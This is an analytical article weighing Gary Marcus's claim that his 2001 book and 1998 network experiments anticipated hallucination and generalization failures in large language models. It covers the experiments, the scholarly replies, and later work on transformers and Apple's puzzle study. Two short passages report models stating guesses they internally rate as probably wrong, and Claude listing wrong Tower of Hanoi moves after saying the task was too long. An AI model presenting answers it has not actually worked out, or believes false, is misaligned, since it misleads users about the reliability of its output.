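# Gary Marcus's claim that The Algebraic Mind foresaw the failures of large language models

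## What Marcus says he foresaw, and what the book argued

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University and one of the best-known critics of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. His book *The Algebraic Mind* (MIT Press, 2001) examines how human thought works and why the most popular neural networks of the 1990s were poor models of it. Marcus now says that he anticipated two faults of today's language models in the book and in experiments he published in 1998. One is hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact. The other is poor generalization under distribution shift, which occurs when the data a model encounters in use differ from the data it was trained on.

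### The claim in its several wordings

Marcus has made the claim in stronger and weaker forms. In October 2026, his X profile included a strong version, that he "warned about hallucinations in 2001". The author's note to his May 2025 newsletter post, *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, similarly describes him as "warning people about the inherent problem of hallucinations in neural networks since 2001". Neither version names the book, but both give the year it was published.

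Marcus made the most explicit link between the book and hallucination earlier, in an author's note at the foot of a post about a September 2023 research paper. The note calls *The Algebraic Mind* his most important work, one that "anticipates current issues with hallucination, distribution shift, generalization, factuality and compositionality". (Compositionality is the capacity to build and understand new combinations of familiar parts.) The post mentions hallucination only in that note, and is otherwise about a different failure. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not automatically learn that B is A. When a model trained on "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" was asked for the ninth chancellor, it gave Scholz's name no higher probability than a random name. Marcus connected this failure to his book's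 argument that networks without explicit variables cannot extrapolate beyond the space of their training examples.

Marcus's claim about generalization is more detailed and goes back further. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, a June 2025 post about a paper from Apple, he referred to "the training distribution argument that I have been making since 1998" and called it the crux of both the 1998 paper and the 2001 book. He repeated the date that month in a Guardian article, *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*. Around the end of 2024, he had told Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path*, an interview for Communications of the ACM, that his 1998 examples showed "what people now call the problem of distribution shift", acknowledging that the term came later.

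Marcus makes the mildest version of the claim in *Humans versus Machines*, a post that was online by October 2024, where he writes that his 2001 book explains "what a different generalization process might look like". This means the book sketched an alternative, which could be true even if it contained no warning. The strongest version is in World Science Festival's *Gary Marcus*, a speaker's biography that credits him with "anticipating many of the current limitations decades in advance" but does not name them.

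In a 2026 conversation with the physicist Brian Greene, World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, Marcus also said that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he saw at once that it would hallucinate and wrote so at the time. He admitted that he had not expected it to become so popular. A correct forecast about a named product in the month of its release does not establish that he foresaw the failures of large language models two decades earlier.

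### Neural networks and language models

A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which holds a number, its activation. Connections link the units, and each connection has a weight, another number, which fixes how strongly one unit pushes the next one up or down. In a multilayer perceptron, the book's main target, activity passes from input units through one or more layers of hidden units to output units. Every unit above the input layer adds up what reaches it and passes the total through a fixed function *f*:

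aⱼ = f(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit *i* in the layer below, and wᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection from *i* to *j*. For example, a network for the English past tense would take a code for the sounds of *walk* on its input units and should produce the code for *walked* on its output units.

At first the weights are random and so is the output. Training improves them by example. The usual learning rule, back-propagation, compares the output with the right answer, works backwards through the layers to find each connection's share of the error, and adjusts the connection in proportion to that share:

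Δwᵢⱼ = η δⱼ aᵢ

The constant η sets the size of the steps, and δⱼ is the part of the error attributed to unit *j*. Whatever such a network has learned about the past tense after many thousands of corrections is stored in its weights, and nobody writes the rule "add *-ed*" into it.

Marcus objects to the result because, as he told Hoffmann, "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function". A network can reproduce every pair of words in its training set, and most pairs that resemble them, without learning the rule that generates the pairs. He described the training examples to Greene as a cloud of points. Networks generalize reasonably well to new points inside the cloud (interpolation) but start to fail outside it (extrapolation). He often illustrates this with a 1998 network that learned to copy even numbers and then failed on odd ones.

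A large language model is a far bigger network, usually with billions of weights. Its developers train it by back-propagation on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write, the model produces a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Researchers in the 1990s trained networks to predict the next word on a much smaller scale, using the simple recurrent network, which feeds its previous hidden state back in along with each new word. Most current language models use the transformer, a 2017 design that alternates layers of the multilayer-perceptron type with attention layers, which let the network draw on any earlier part of the text. Marcus calls multilayer perceptrons the ancestors of language models, which is fair, but they lacked attention, which he could not have examined in 2001.

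Marcus attributes hallucination to next-word prediction. His example in May 2025 was an AI-written biography of the actor Harry Shearer, who was born in Los Angeles. The biography called Shearer British and gave the name of his character in the film *This Is Spinal Tap* as "David Stanhill" instead of Derek Smalls. Shearer belongs to several groups, such as actors and comedians, that include many British people, so words for those groups often occur near the word "British". Marcus reasoned that a system that predicts words from nearby words is therefore likely to produce "British actor". He added that language models lack the database of records that any proper business would keep, so in his account they apply a fact about a category to a person and have no record of that person to prevent the error.

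Marcus wrote in *Humans versus Machines* that language models "literally don't know the difference between truth and falsehood". The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* replies to arguments of this type that the model is making its best guess while representing internally that the guess is probably wrong. It cites evidence that researchers who look inside a model during a hallucination find active features related to deception. If that is right, the missing record is only part of the explanation, and we must also explain why the model answers when it could decline.

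### The book's three hypotheses

In 2001 Marcus entered a dispute about how the human mind works. David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their collaborators had argued in the two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986) that the mind is much less like a computer than many had supposed. Their approach, connectionism, explains the mind through networks of simple, neuron-like units. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, held the opposing view that the mind works by symbol manipulation, meaning computation with variables, rules and structured records, as in algebra or ordinary programs.

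Marcus came to the question through children's grammar. As a graduate student at MIT, he worked with the psychologist Steven Pinker on errors such as *breaked* and *eated*. Some connectionists had pointed out that networks make similar errors. Marcus told Greene that the resemblance faded on closer study because the networks, unlike people, depended heavily on a verb's similarity to verbs in their training data. In the book's third chapter, *Relations between Variables*, he notes that English speakers readily turn *outgorbachev* into *outgorbacheved*, though no familiar verb sounds like it.

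Symbol manipulation, as Marcus reconstructed it on pages 3 and 4 of *The Algebraic Mind*, is a family of three hypotheses:

- The mind represents abstract relationships between variables. A variable is a placeholder for any member of a category. Someone who knows that ducks like to swim need not store the fact separately for Daffy and for Donald, and can apply it to a duck never met before.
- The mind has recursively structured representations, in which parts can contain further parts. That is how a person can tell the thought of the book that is on the table from the thought of the table that is on the book.
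- The mind distinguishes individuals from kinds, for instance Felix from cats in general.

Marcus insisted that the three ideas, about variables, structure and individuals, "can stand or fall separately", and he judged multilayer perceptrons differently on each. He was milder about variables than his later summaries suggest. He granted on page 5 that all multilayer perceptrons can in principle represent relationships between variables, though only some do, and that some can even acquire rules from limited training data. He objected that only the models that implemented such relationships captured certain facts about human behaviour. He was harsher about structure and individuals, arguing that the representational schemes "most widely used in multilayer perceptrons" could support neither. This criticism still applied only to the customary ways of coding information in these networks and did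 not rule out others.

For each hypothesis, Marcus also suggested how nerve cells might implement it. The book's subtitle is *Integrating Connectionism and Cognitive Science*, and he hoped for a network that implements symbol manipulation rather than replacing it. He wrote on page 3 that if the brain turned out to contain such a network, working out how it implements symbol manipulation would be "an enormous advance".

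Marcus hedged the argument. In the preface he complained that audiences kept taking him for an enemy of neural networks, when he was "opposed only to a particular subset of the possible connectionist models", those with very little innate structure that learn by back-propagation. He described that subset as a small corner of a vast space of possible networks, and more than twenty years later he told Hoffmann that AI research was "stuck in one corner". On page 2 he wrote that whether a given network implements symbol manipulation is an empirical question, which takes a clear understanding of that network to answer. On page 6 he confined his evidence to language and higher-level cognition, and said he could not rule out alternatives that had "not yet been proposed".

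These qualifications give one reason to apply the book's argument to language models and one reason for caution. A language model learns by back-propagation and starts with little built-in knowledge, so it belongs to the class of models that Marcus opposed. But if it runs on a transformer, it uses a design that nobody had proposed in 2001. By the standard of page 2, someone would have to examine that design anew before extending the book's conclusions to it.

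### Four questions for a claim to foresight

Each of Marcus's three hypotheses begins with the words "The mind", and his conclusions about networks concern how well they model people. The claim that people keep separate records of individuals and these networks do not is a claim in cognitive science. A reader might infer from it that a machine built on such networks will make up facts about individuals, but that is a further inference, and it matters whether Marcus drew it in print at the time or left it to others.

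Marcus tested small networks, typically with a single hidden layer. His results are more likely to apply to a transformer trained on much of the internet if they follow from back-propagation itself than if they depend on the size of those networks or how they coded their inputs.

A forecast that comes true for an unrelated reason deserves little credit, so it matters what mechanism Marcus expected to cause the failure. He now attributes hallucination to the way language models generalize, writing in *Humans versus Machines* that "The very process that LLMs use to generalize also creates hallucinations". If he is right, an early warning about generalization would cover hallucination too. In 2001, however, he treated generalization in chapter 3 and individuals in chapter 5 as separate questions that could have different answers. Evidence that language models extrapolate badly therefore does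 not confirm what he said about individuals, and the two arguments need to be tested separately.

Marcus openly credits his main predecessors, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They argued in 1988 that thought is systematic: anyone who can think one thing can also think others related to it in content. Marcus (1998) quoted them near the start of his paper, next to his own example, in which a person who hears the new name Dweezil as the subject of a sentence can at once use it as the object of another. In his post on the reversal curse, he went further and said that the very example was at the centre of their critique. He also did not claim in 2001 to have invented the machinery he was defending, since the psychologist John Anderson had built all of it into theories of the mind from 1976 on. Only a narrower part could be Marcus's own, namely the trained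 networks that failed in a predictable place and the explanation of that failure in terms of how they learn.

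## The 1998 identity experiment and why the network failed

The even-and-odd example that Marcus still uses comes from a simulation in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998), in which he trained multilayer perceptrons on a very simple task, copying binary numbers. Each network was supposed to output the same string of ten 0s and 1s that it received, which is the identity function, f(x) = x. It had 10 input units, one for each digit, 10 hidden units and 10 output units.

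In one condition, Marcus trained the network on all 1,024 possible strings, and it learned to copy them. In the other, he trained it only on even numbers, which in binary always end in 0, and then tested it on odd numbers, which it failed to copy. When given a string of 1s, it changed the last 1 to a 0. Marcus varied the learning rate, the number of hidden units, the number of hidden layers and the order of the examples, and the network still failed.

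Unlike the network, the adults Marcus tested on a five-digit version of the problem consistently answered 11111 with 11111. He called this testing informal and gave no numbers, so the evidence about people is weak, though few readers will doubt the result.

Marcus called the network's answer "a perfectly reasonable induction", because the last digit was never 1 in training and the examples gave no reason to expect a 1 there. Suppose someone learns that 2 goes with 2, 4 with 4, 6 with 6 and 8 with 8, and must say what goes with 7. Most people say 7, but the rule "copy even numbers and subtract one from odd numbers" fits the examples just as well and gives 6. In the book Marcus repeated that there was "no flaw in the training algorithm itself". He objected that a network that generalizes this way is a poor model of a person.

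### The training space

Marcus defined a "training space" to specify exactly where such networks fail. He assumed that every input consists of features with two possible values each, such as a digit that is 0 or 1. The training space contains every input made up only of feature values that occurred in training, even if that combination never did. He used this space to distinguish interpolation, which stays inside it, from extrapolation, which goes outside it.

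In the book's four-digit example, a network learns to copy 0000, 0100, 1010 and 1110. Each of the first three digits varies, but the last is always 0.

| Test input | In the training set? | In the training space? |
|---|---|---|
| 1010 | Yes | Yes |
| 1100 | No | Yes |
| 1111 | No | No |

The string 1100 is new, but each of its digits appeared in the same place during training. The string 1111 ends in 1, which never appeared in the last place.

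Whether an input lies outside the training space depends on how the modeller codes it. Many networks of the 1990s had a separate unit for each word, person or quantity, so any new one fell outside the space. One well-known model predicted which way a balance beam would tip and had one input unit for each possible number of weights on a peg. If its training never went beyond four weights, a peg with five lay outside its training space.

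### Why the learning rule blocks transfer

Marcus traced the failure to back-propagation. For a connection from unit *i* to output unit *j*, the rule with its error term written out is:

Δwᵢⱼ = η (tⱼ − aⱼ) aⱼ (1 − aⱼ) aᵢ

The learning rate η and the sending unit's activation aᵢ are as before, tⱼ is the target, or correct value, for the output unit, and aⱼ is that unit's actual output. The error term is more complicated for connections lower in the network, but the rule still multiplies it by the sending unit's activation.

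In the four-digit case, the last input unit is 0 in every training example. The last factor is therefore 0, and so is the whole product, however large the error. The connections from that unit keep their initial random weights. Marcus called this input independence, because nothing that happens at the other input units can change those weights.

The output side explains why the network answers with a 0. Suppose that early in training every output unit has an activation of 0.5, a hidden unit connected to them has an activation of 0.8, and the learning rate is 0.1. The network receives 1010. For the first output unit the target is 1, so the weight changes by 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = +0.01. For the last output unit the target is 0, and the same calculation gives −0.01. Because that unit's target is 0 in every example, every correction pushes it towards 0, until it outputs 0 almost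 regardless of the input. The rule for updating the last unit's weights doesn't include the first unit's target, activation or weights. The first three units can therefore learn to copy perfectly without affecting the weights that feed the fourth. Marcus called this output independence, and the two properties together training independence. He concluded that such a network amounts to a set of separate classifiers, one per output unit, each of which has to learn its own task from its own examples.

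Some parts of the derivation are stronger than others. Output units do affect one another indirectly, because their errors help shape the hidden units they share. Marcus acknowledged this in the book and answered that the final step, from hidden units to outputs, must still be learned separately for each output. If the silent input unit is fixed at a value other than 0, its weights do change, and for that case he relied on results from his simulations.

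Back-propagation also does not produce the failure by itself. If a single input unit represents the whole number by its level of activation and feeds a single output unit, the network can copy any number once training sets one weight to 1. The network fails only when the learning rule adjusts each connection separately and the coding scheme spreads one variable over many units. The Algebraic Mind states this condition more clearly than the 1998 paper. Because of it, Marcus did not claim that multilayer perceptrons in general cannot represent rules.

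### Roses, blickets and reversed strings

Marcus ran a similar test on the simple recurrent network, which many psychologists then regarded as a promising model of how people learn grammar. His version had 13 input units, 13 output units, 40 hidden units and 40 context units, which hold the previous hidden state. He trained it on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", then gave it "a blicket is a". People tend to continue with "blicket", but the network never activated the unit for that word. Depending on its initial random weights, it activated *rose* or *tulip*, or no word strongly. Output independence predicts this result, because each word had its own unit and training on *rose* and *tulip* did not train the *blicket* unit to switch on in the right context.

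One could object that the network lacked the years of experience people bring to such puzzles. Marcus replied that more examples of the same kind would not help, because a network could learn "an X is an X" for 999 words and still fail on the thousandth. To test whether a different kind of experience would help, he first trained the ten-digit network to copy all the strings, odd and even, so that it had used every unit with both values. He then used only even numbers to train it to reverse strings (11001 reversed is 10011). It did not reverse odd numbers correctly, so a unit that is familiar from one task can still lie outside the training space of another.

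People do not have this trouble. After seeing that WXH becomes HXW and HKX becomes XKH, they readily turn SOC into COS, and they can do the same with squiggles that are not letters. For the book, Marcus added a network with a switch unit that set whether it copied a string or inverted it, changing every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0. He trained it to invert all 16 strings but to copy only half of them. It could not copy 1111, even though its inversion training had included the critical digit.

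These tests show that a little relevant background is not enough. But a single earlier task provides far less experience than a child has, and the claim that no amount of experience would help rests on the equations, which apply only to certain kinds of network and coding.

### Whether people leave their training space

Jeffrey Elman, who had introduced the simple recurrent network, replied at a 1998 symposium. *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* argued that "outside the training space" is ambiguous. Most readers would take it to cover any input that did not occur in training, including a familiar word in a new position. Marcus meant only inputs with a feature the network had never had a chance to learn. Elman accepted that networks fail in that case but did not see this as a problem, since animals fail too. People cannot see infrared light, and cats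 raised without horizontal stripes did not develop neurons that respond to horizontal edges.

The analogy fits the copying experiment better than the reversal test, because a network that has already copied odd numbers can detect the last digit. Elman was replying to Marcus's contribution to the symposium and did not discuss the reversal test.

He found the wider sense of the phrase more interesting and ran a simulation to show that networks can generalize in that sense. He trained a simple recurrent network on 1,000 sentences of an artificial language in which the word *boy* never occurred as a direct object. Early in training, the network assigned *boy* a low probability after "the girl talks to". After 10,000 training steps, it predicted *boy* there along with the other words for people, because *boy* had appeared in some of the same contexts as *girl*, *Sue* and *Bob* elsewhere.

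Marcus answered in chapter 3 that this was a different problem. Many words can follow "the girl talks to", and the network only has to recognize that *boy* belongs to a class it already knows. Only one word correctly completes "a blicket is a", and the network can't find it by recognizing a known class. Marcus called functions of the second kind universally quantified one-to-one mappings, meaning that they hold for every member of a category and give each input its own output. The distinction is sound, and Elman's simulation did not test such a function.

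The two men had also observed much the same behaviour but judged it differently. When Elman continued training without any sentence that had *boy* as an object, the network stopped predicting *boy* in that position. He considered this sensible because some gaps in a language are real. English speakers say "she melted the ice" but not "she disappeared the ice". Marcus had taught a network that both Susan and Mary could follow "John loves", and found that it also predicted both after "John blickets". He then trained it on "John blickets Susan" alone, and its prediction of Mary declined. He objected that hearing "John blickets Susan" does not make a person less willing to accept "John blickets Mary".

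Elman also pointed out that a network can represent words as patterns over shared features instead of giving each word its own unit, so that a new word is a new combination of familiar parts. Marcus replied that such patterns become ambiguous when a network has to predict several words at once. If four words have the codes 1010, 1100, 0011 and 0101, then activating the first and last together gives 1111, and so does activating the middle two. An unpublished 1988 version of Elman's model used codes of this kind and was still making many mistakes after five passes through 10,000 sentences.

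Hadley (2001), in *Very Rapid Induction of General Patterns*, used the point about shared features to challenge Marcus's account of people. The word *blicket* is new, but all its sounds and letters are familiar. Unless Marcus could show that people represent each word with its own unit, there was no reason to suppose that they leave their training space when they complete the sentence. The same doubt applies to present-day language models, which build unfamiliar words out of familiar tokens. Hadley added that people pick up even a nonsense pattern such as "Rose biffle biffle zarple zarple rose" within seconds, too fast in his view for the brain to have trained a network on it. They must be drawing on skills they already have, and a fair test would determine whether a network could do that too.

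This is the most serious objection, because it casts doubt on whether "outside the training space" describes what people do at all. But the difference in behaviour remains, and Hadley himself agreed with Marcus that it was a real challenge to connectionists who wanted to do without symbols.

### Replacing symbols or implementing them

Some networks did solve the copying task, as Marcus acknowledged. In one model by Keith Holyoak and John Hummel, separate units stand for a variable and its current value, and firing in the same rhythm links them. Marcus counted such models as support for his position. He used a distinction from Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince between eliminative connectionism, which aims to replace symbol manipulation, and implementational connectionism, which aims to show how neurons could carry it out. He argued only against the eliminative kind.

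Critics of his drafts had suggested a network with one input unit and one output unit, plus a control device that moves along the string and feeds the network one digit at a time. This system copies odd numbers easily. Marcus replied that it simply runs a short program that copies each digit in turn, and that the control device handles most of the task.

Opponents understandably found this frustrating, because Marcus could count failed networks as evidence against connectionism and successful ones as symbol manipulation. He insisted that the argument was "not a tautology". He wrote that some connectionist network could represent every function in the paper, so he was not saying that only systems with variables can handle variables. He claimed that the networks he criticized could not *learn* the functions from limited examples, which a single simulation could have disproved. He also judged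 whether a network implemented a symbolic procedure by whether the two matched in both their predictions and their intermediate steps, not by whether the network succeeded.

That defence works for the networks he tested, but less well for networks that nobody had yet built. In 1998 he wrote that learning rules that treat units as a group "might well be" implementations of systems with variables, which classifies their successes in advance. He is more careful in the book, where he mentions researchers then developing such rules and leaves open whether the result would be an alternative to symbols or an implementation of them. In the opening chapter he also drops Pinker and Prince's labels, partly because people tended to put "mere" in front of "implementational".

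### The infant study and its critics

The dispute sharpened in 1999, when Marcus and three colleagues published an experiment with seven-month-old infants. For two minutes the infants heard three-syllable "sentences" that followed one pattern, either ABA (*ga na ga*, *li ti li*) or ABB. They then heard sentences made entirely of new syllables, and half of these sentences followed the familiar pattern. The infants looked longer at flashing lights when the accompanying sentence broke the pattern, as *wo fe fe* did after ABA training. They had apparently learned something that carried over to syllables they had not heard in training. When Marcus gave a simple recurrent network the same task, it could not predict how the new sentences would end.

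Other connectionists doubted that the infants needed rules. Learning in a network carries over to new inputs when they activate some of the same units as the old ones, and this overlap can arise in the hidden layers even if the raw inputs have nothing in common. The infants might have followed a pattern of louder and softer syllables, or their hearing might automatically register whether a syllable repeats the one before it. Either cue could allow ordinary statistical learning to carry over to new syllables.

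Within a year researchers had proposed at least nine models of the result. Marcus reviewed them in chapter 3 and concluded that the successful ones all contained some operation that applies to every possible syllable. One model compared syllables with special units whose behaviour its designers had fixed in advance for any pair. Another, by Mark Seidenberg and Elman, learned to classify sentences from an external teacher's corrections, and Marcus objected that the teacher itself applied a rule, giving 1 if two syllables were the same and 0 otherwise.

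In *Networks are not 'hidden rules'*, Seidenberg and Elman (1999) replied that training a network to sort items into two groups does not put a rule into the network. They accused Marcus of changing the meaning of "rule" to fit whatever networks did. In the same issue, Marcus agreed about the network but answered that the rule was in the teacher, which was part of the system. By this point the two sides differed little. Both allowed that infants might detect sameness, but they disagreed about whether a built-in detector of sameness already counts as a rule. The looking times could not settle that question.

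Gerry Altmann and Zoltan Dienes had built a modified recurrent network that reproduced the original findings without any operation of this kind. Marcus worked out that the network made a testable prediction about a new case: infants who first heard *wo fe wo* would then look longer at *fe wo fe* than at *fe wo wo*. He and his colleague Shoba Bandi Rao ran the experiment, and the infants looked longer at *fe wo wo*, as they should if they had learned the ABA pattern. This is better evidence than the tally of models, because the result could have contradicted him and did not depend on what counts as a rule.

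### The forerunners Marcus named

Marcus acknowledged that much of the argument was older than 1998. Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of the perceptron, had written in 1962 that a simple perceptron never abstracts a relation such as "A above B" and can learn it only by being taught every case individually. Marcus quoted the passage in his conclusion and again at the start of chapter 3 of the book. He described his own contribution as showing that networks with hidden layers have the same weakness.

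In 1987 John Denker and colleagues reported that layered networks do not settle on the solutions people seem to prefer. Pinker and Prince complained in 1988 that such networks do not easily provide variables that stand for individuals regardless of their features. David Touretzky argued in 1991 that for some functions the training set must include almost every possible input-output pair, and he suggested something close to Marcus's picture of a network as a set of independent classifiers. In a footnote, Marcus also credited Steven Phillips with reaching a similar conclusion in 1994 by a somewhat different argument.

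By 1998, the complaint that neural networks generalize differently from people was familiar. Marcus defined in advance which new inputs would cause trouble, showed in simulations that networks failed on those inputs, and derived the failure from the learning rule.

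## Whether the generalization argument holds for large language models

Marcus's 1998 result covers only inputs with a feature value that never occurred in training. His present claim is wider. He said in June 2025 that neural networks can generalize within the distribution of their training data but tend to break down outside it. An input made entirely of familiar parts can still fall outside that distribution, because the distribution also includes how often feature values occur together, how long the problems are and how people usually word them.

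The 1998 result does not prove the wider claim. Marcus derived the failure on odd numbers from connections that training had either left at their random starting values or pushed towards 0. When a language model is given a long puzzle in ordinary English, training has already adjusted the connections for every word many times. If the model fails, the cause must be something else that is not described by the 1998 equations.

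The wider claim is also harder to test. Marcus knew which 512 even numbers his network had seen, whereas few people outside an AI company know what text went into its models. That makes it easy to assume afterwards that any problem a model solved resembled its training data and any problem it failed did not.

### Copying a new word in a transformer

Marcus's recurrent network failed on "a blicket is a" because *blicket* had its own untrained output unit. A language model would probably split *blicket* into tokens such as *bl* and *icket*, which occur in many other words, so it has trained connections for both. The model also applies the same weights at every position, whereas the ten-digit network had a separate unit for each digit position.

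Attention can then do the copying. Each attention head, one of many small units in an attention layer, scores the earlier tokens for relevance and adds up what they contribute:

output = Σᵢ αᵢ W vᵢ

Here vᵢ is a list of numbers that represents token *i*, αᵢ is the share of attention it receives, and W is a table of weights that the head uses for every token. If training on *rose* and *tulip* has set W so that the head passes on the identity of whichever token it attends to, the head can also pass on *bl*. Marcus's output independence fails here because training on one word changes the weights that handle another.

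In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Given "a blicket is a", such a head finds the first *a* and predicts *bl*, the token after it. Once *bl* has been added to the text, the head predicts *icket* in the same way. These heads also work on repeated strings of random tokens, where a word's class is no help in predicting what comes next.

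In 2025, Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues studied how a language model continues ABA and ABB patterns, the kind Marcus had played to infants. They found early attention heads that turned tokens into something like variables, based on which tokens matched. Later heads continued the pattern over those variables, and the last ones looked up the token each variable stood for. Marcus could fairly call this an implementation of symbol manipulation, since it matches a symbolic procedure step by step. But the network learned the procedure through back-propagation, and its designers had not built in the pattern or the variables. His 1998 claim, however, was about learning from limited examples, and language models learn from a very large number of them.

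None of this guarantees that a transformer will copy correctly. If one were trained from scratch only on even binary numbers, its training data would still contain no examples ending in 1, and it might learn to end every answer in 0. The architecture removes Marcus's reason for expecting failure, so whether a given model fails has to be tested by experiment.

His mechanism does seem to survive in one odd corner. In early 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found "glitch tokens" that the GPT models of the time could not repeat. One was *SolidGoldMagikarp*, a Reddit username that had become a single token. When they asked a GPT-3 model to repeat it, the model answered "distribute". The likely explanation is that the name was common in the text used to choose the tokens but almost absent from the text used to train the model. The usual rule for adjusting a language model's output weights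 is:

Δwᵢₖ = η (tₖ − pₖ) hᵢ

In this rule, hᵢ is the activation of hidden unit *i*, pₖ is the probability the model gave to token *k*, and tₖ is 1 if that token came next and 0 if it did not. For a token that never comes next, tₖ is always 0, so every correction lowers its probability, as happened to the last digit in 1998. Its input connections get no useful training either, because it never appears. Rumbelow and Watkins did not compare their tokens with Marcus's odd numbers. The parallel is an inference from the equations, and it covers only a few neglected tokens.

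### Apple's puzzle experiment

In June 2025, Marcus's main evidence about newer models was *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025). It tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer. It cited *The Algebraic Mind* in calling for more research on how well such models manipulate symbols.

"The Illusion of Thinking" uses four puzzles that can be enlarged without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping the player swaps two rows of checkers, and in Blocks World the player rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and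 no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each had 25 attempts at every puzzle size, and Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked the moves, and one illegal move failed the attempt. On small puzzles, ordinary versions of the models did as well as the reasoning versions or better. On medium puzzles, the reasoning versions did better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds solved none. Near that size, the reasoning versions began to write shorter reasoning, though they were well below the token limit.

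| Discs in the Tower of Hanoi | Fewest moves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | Claude solved nearly all |
| 7 | 127 | Claude solved fewer than 80% |
| 8 | 255 | Claude solved almost none, DeepSeek-R1 18.2% |
| 9 | 511 | DeepSeek-R1 solved almost none |
| 10 | 1,023 | Models typically made their first error near move 100 |

Marcus read the figures for Claude at seven and eight discs from the paper's graphs. They show a steeper drop than occasional mistakes would produce. Eight discs take about twice as many moves as seven, so if Claude made mistakes at a steady rate per move and solved 80% of the seven-disc puzzles, it should have solved about 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the eight-disc ones.

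The team also put the solution method in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. They still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. This result is striking for the Tower of Hanoi, because the method determines every move. It is less informative for Checker Jumping, where the method was a trial-and-error search and the model still had to explore dead ends.

The experiment shows that these models could not reliably carry out a known procedure over hundreds of steps. That is a real weakness, but the experiment did not test extrapolation in Marcus's 1998 sense, because the names of the discs and pegs are familiar tokens and only the length of the task grows.

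The River Crossing results bear more directly on familiarity. Claude failed the puzzle with three pairs of people, which takes 11 moves, though it could manage 31 moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger River Crossing problems are rare on the web. The LessWrong user lawchan, who reran part of the experiment for *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (June 2025), replied that solutions for three pairs are easy to find, including on Wikipedia. But those pages call the puzzle "missionaries and cannibals" or "jealous husbands", and lawchan noticed that models seemed to do much better when the prompt used those names. A system that has learned the rule should not be affected by a change of wording that leaves the problem the same. Lawchan's observation is the best support for Marcus in the dispute, though it comes from a footnote by one of his critics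 that gives no figures.

### The objections and Marcus's replies

The best-known rebuttal was Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which the Claude Opus model wrote. It argued that models had cut their answers short to save space. One model's Tower of Hanoi solution broke off partway with a note that continuing would make the answer too long. However, at about 10 tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for a 12-disc solution. Lawsen conceded that most models collapsed before nine discs, but replied that models end their answers early even when they have room to continue.

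Lawchan's rerun partly supports this. From nine discs up, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm and then listed the wrong moves without working through them. That explains the decline in reasoning on the largest puzzles, but not the failures at eight discs. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus granted that the token limit was a fair objection for 12 discs, but replied that the 255 moves needed for eight discs fit easily within it. Shojaee and colleagues added that with eight discs the first error came after only about 40 moves. To check whether random token choices had caused the errors, they also reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose the most likely token, and it collapsed one disc sooner.

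Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, so models had received zero on puzzles that cannot be solved. The Apple team responded by dropping those cases, and said that the main finding stood because most models already failed at three pairs. Marcus does not mention the unsolvable puzzles in his seven replies. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he dismissed Lawsen's paper as an error-ridden joke. The paper did begin as a joke and did contain errors, but it was right that those puzzles have no solution.

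Lawsen asked several models for a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 discs, and nearly all the programs were correct, although he ran few trials. The solution takes 32,767 moves, but the program fits in a few lines because it has a variable for the number of discs. Marcus called such results a win for "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic programs. He added that a model might retrieve the code from the web. That is quite possible for a textbook exercise, so the test cannot show whether the model understood what it wrote.

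The objection that matters most for the 1998 argument is that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. Marcus acknowledged this and replied that we build computers to do better than people, just as we expect a calculator not to make mistakes. That is a sensible standard for a product, but his original complaint was that networks fail where people succeed without effort, as when an adult copies 11111. Failures on a puzzle that many people also get wrong cannot show that language models lack something people have.

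### Old failures and new mathematics

Critics have long answered that the failures Marcus publishes tend to disappear from later models, and that he has not named a kind of problem that no larger model could solve. Lawchan recalled that GPT-2 could barely string sentences together in 2019, and that GPT-3 struggled with two-digit arithmetic in 2020. By mid-2025, models could often do programming tasks that take a person an hour. In the *Five quick updates*, Marcus conceded that networks handle distribution shift somewhat better than they did in 1998, but still called it the core challenge. He also argued in the *Seven replies* that outsiders cannot tell whether a bigger model is better in general or was trained on the problem in question.

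An unsolved problem avoids part of that difficulty, because no training text contains the answer. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis. In October OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results, most of which came from a single prompt.

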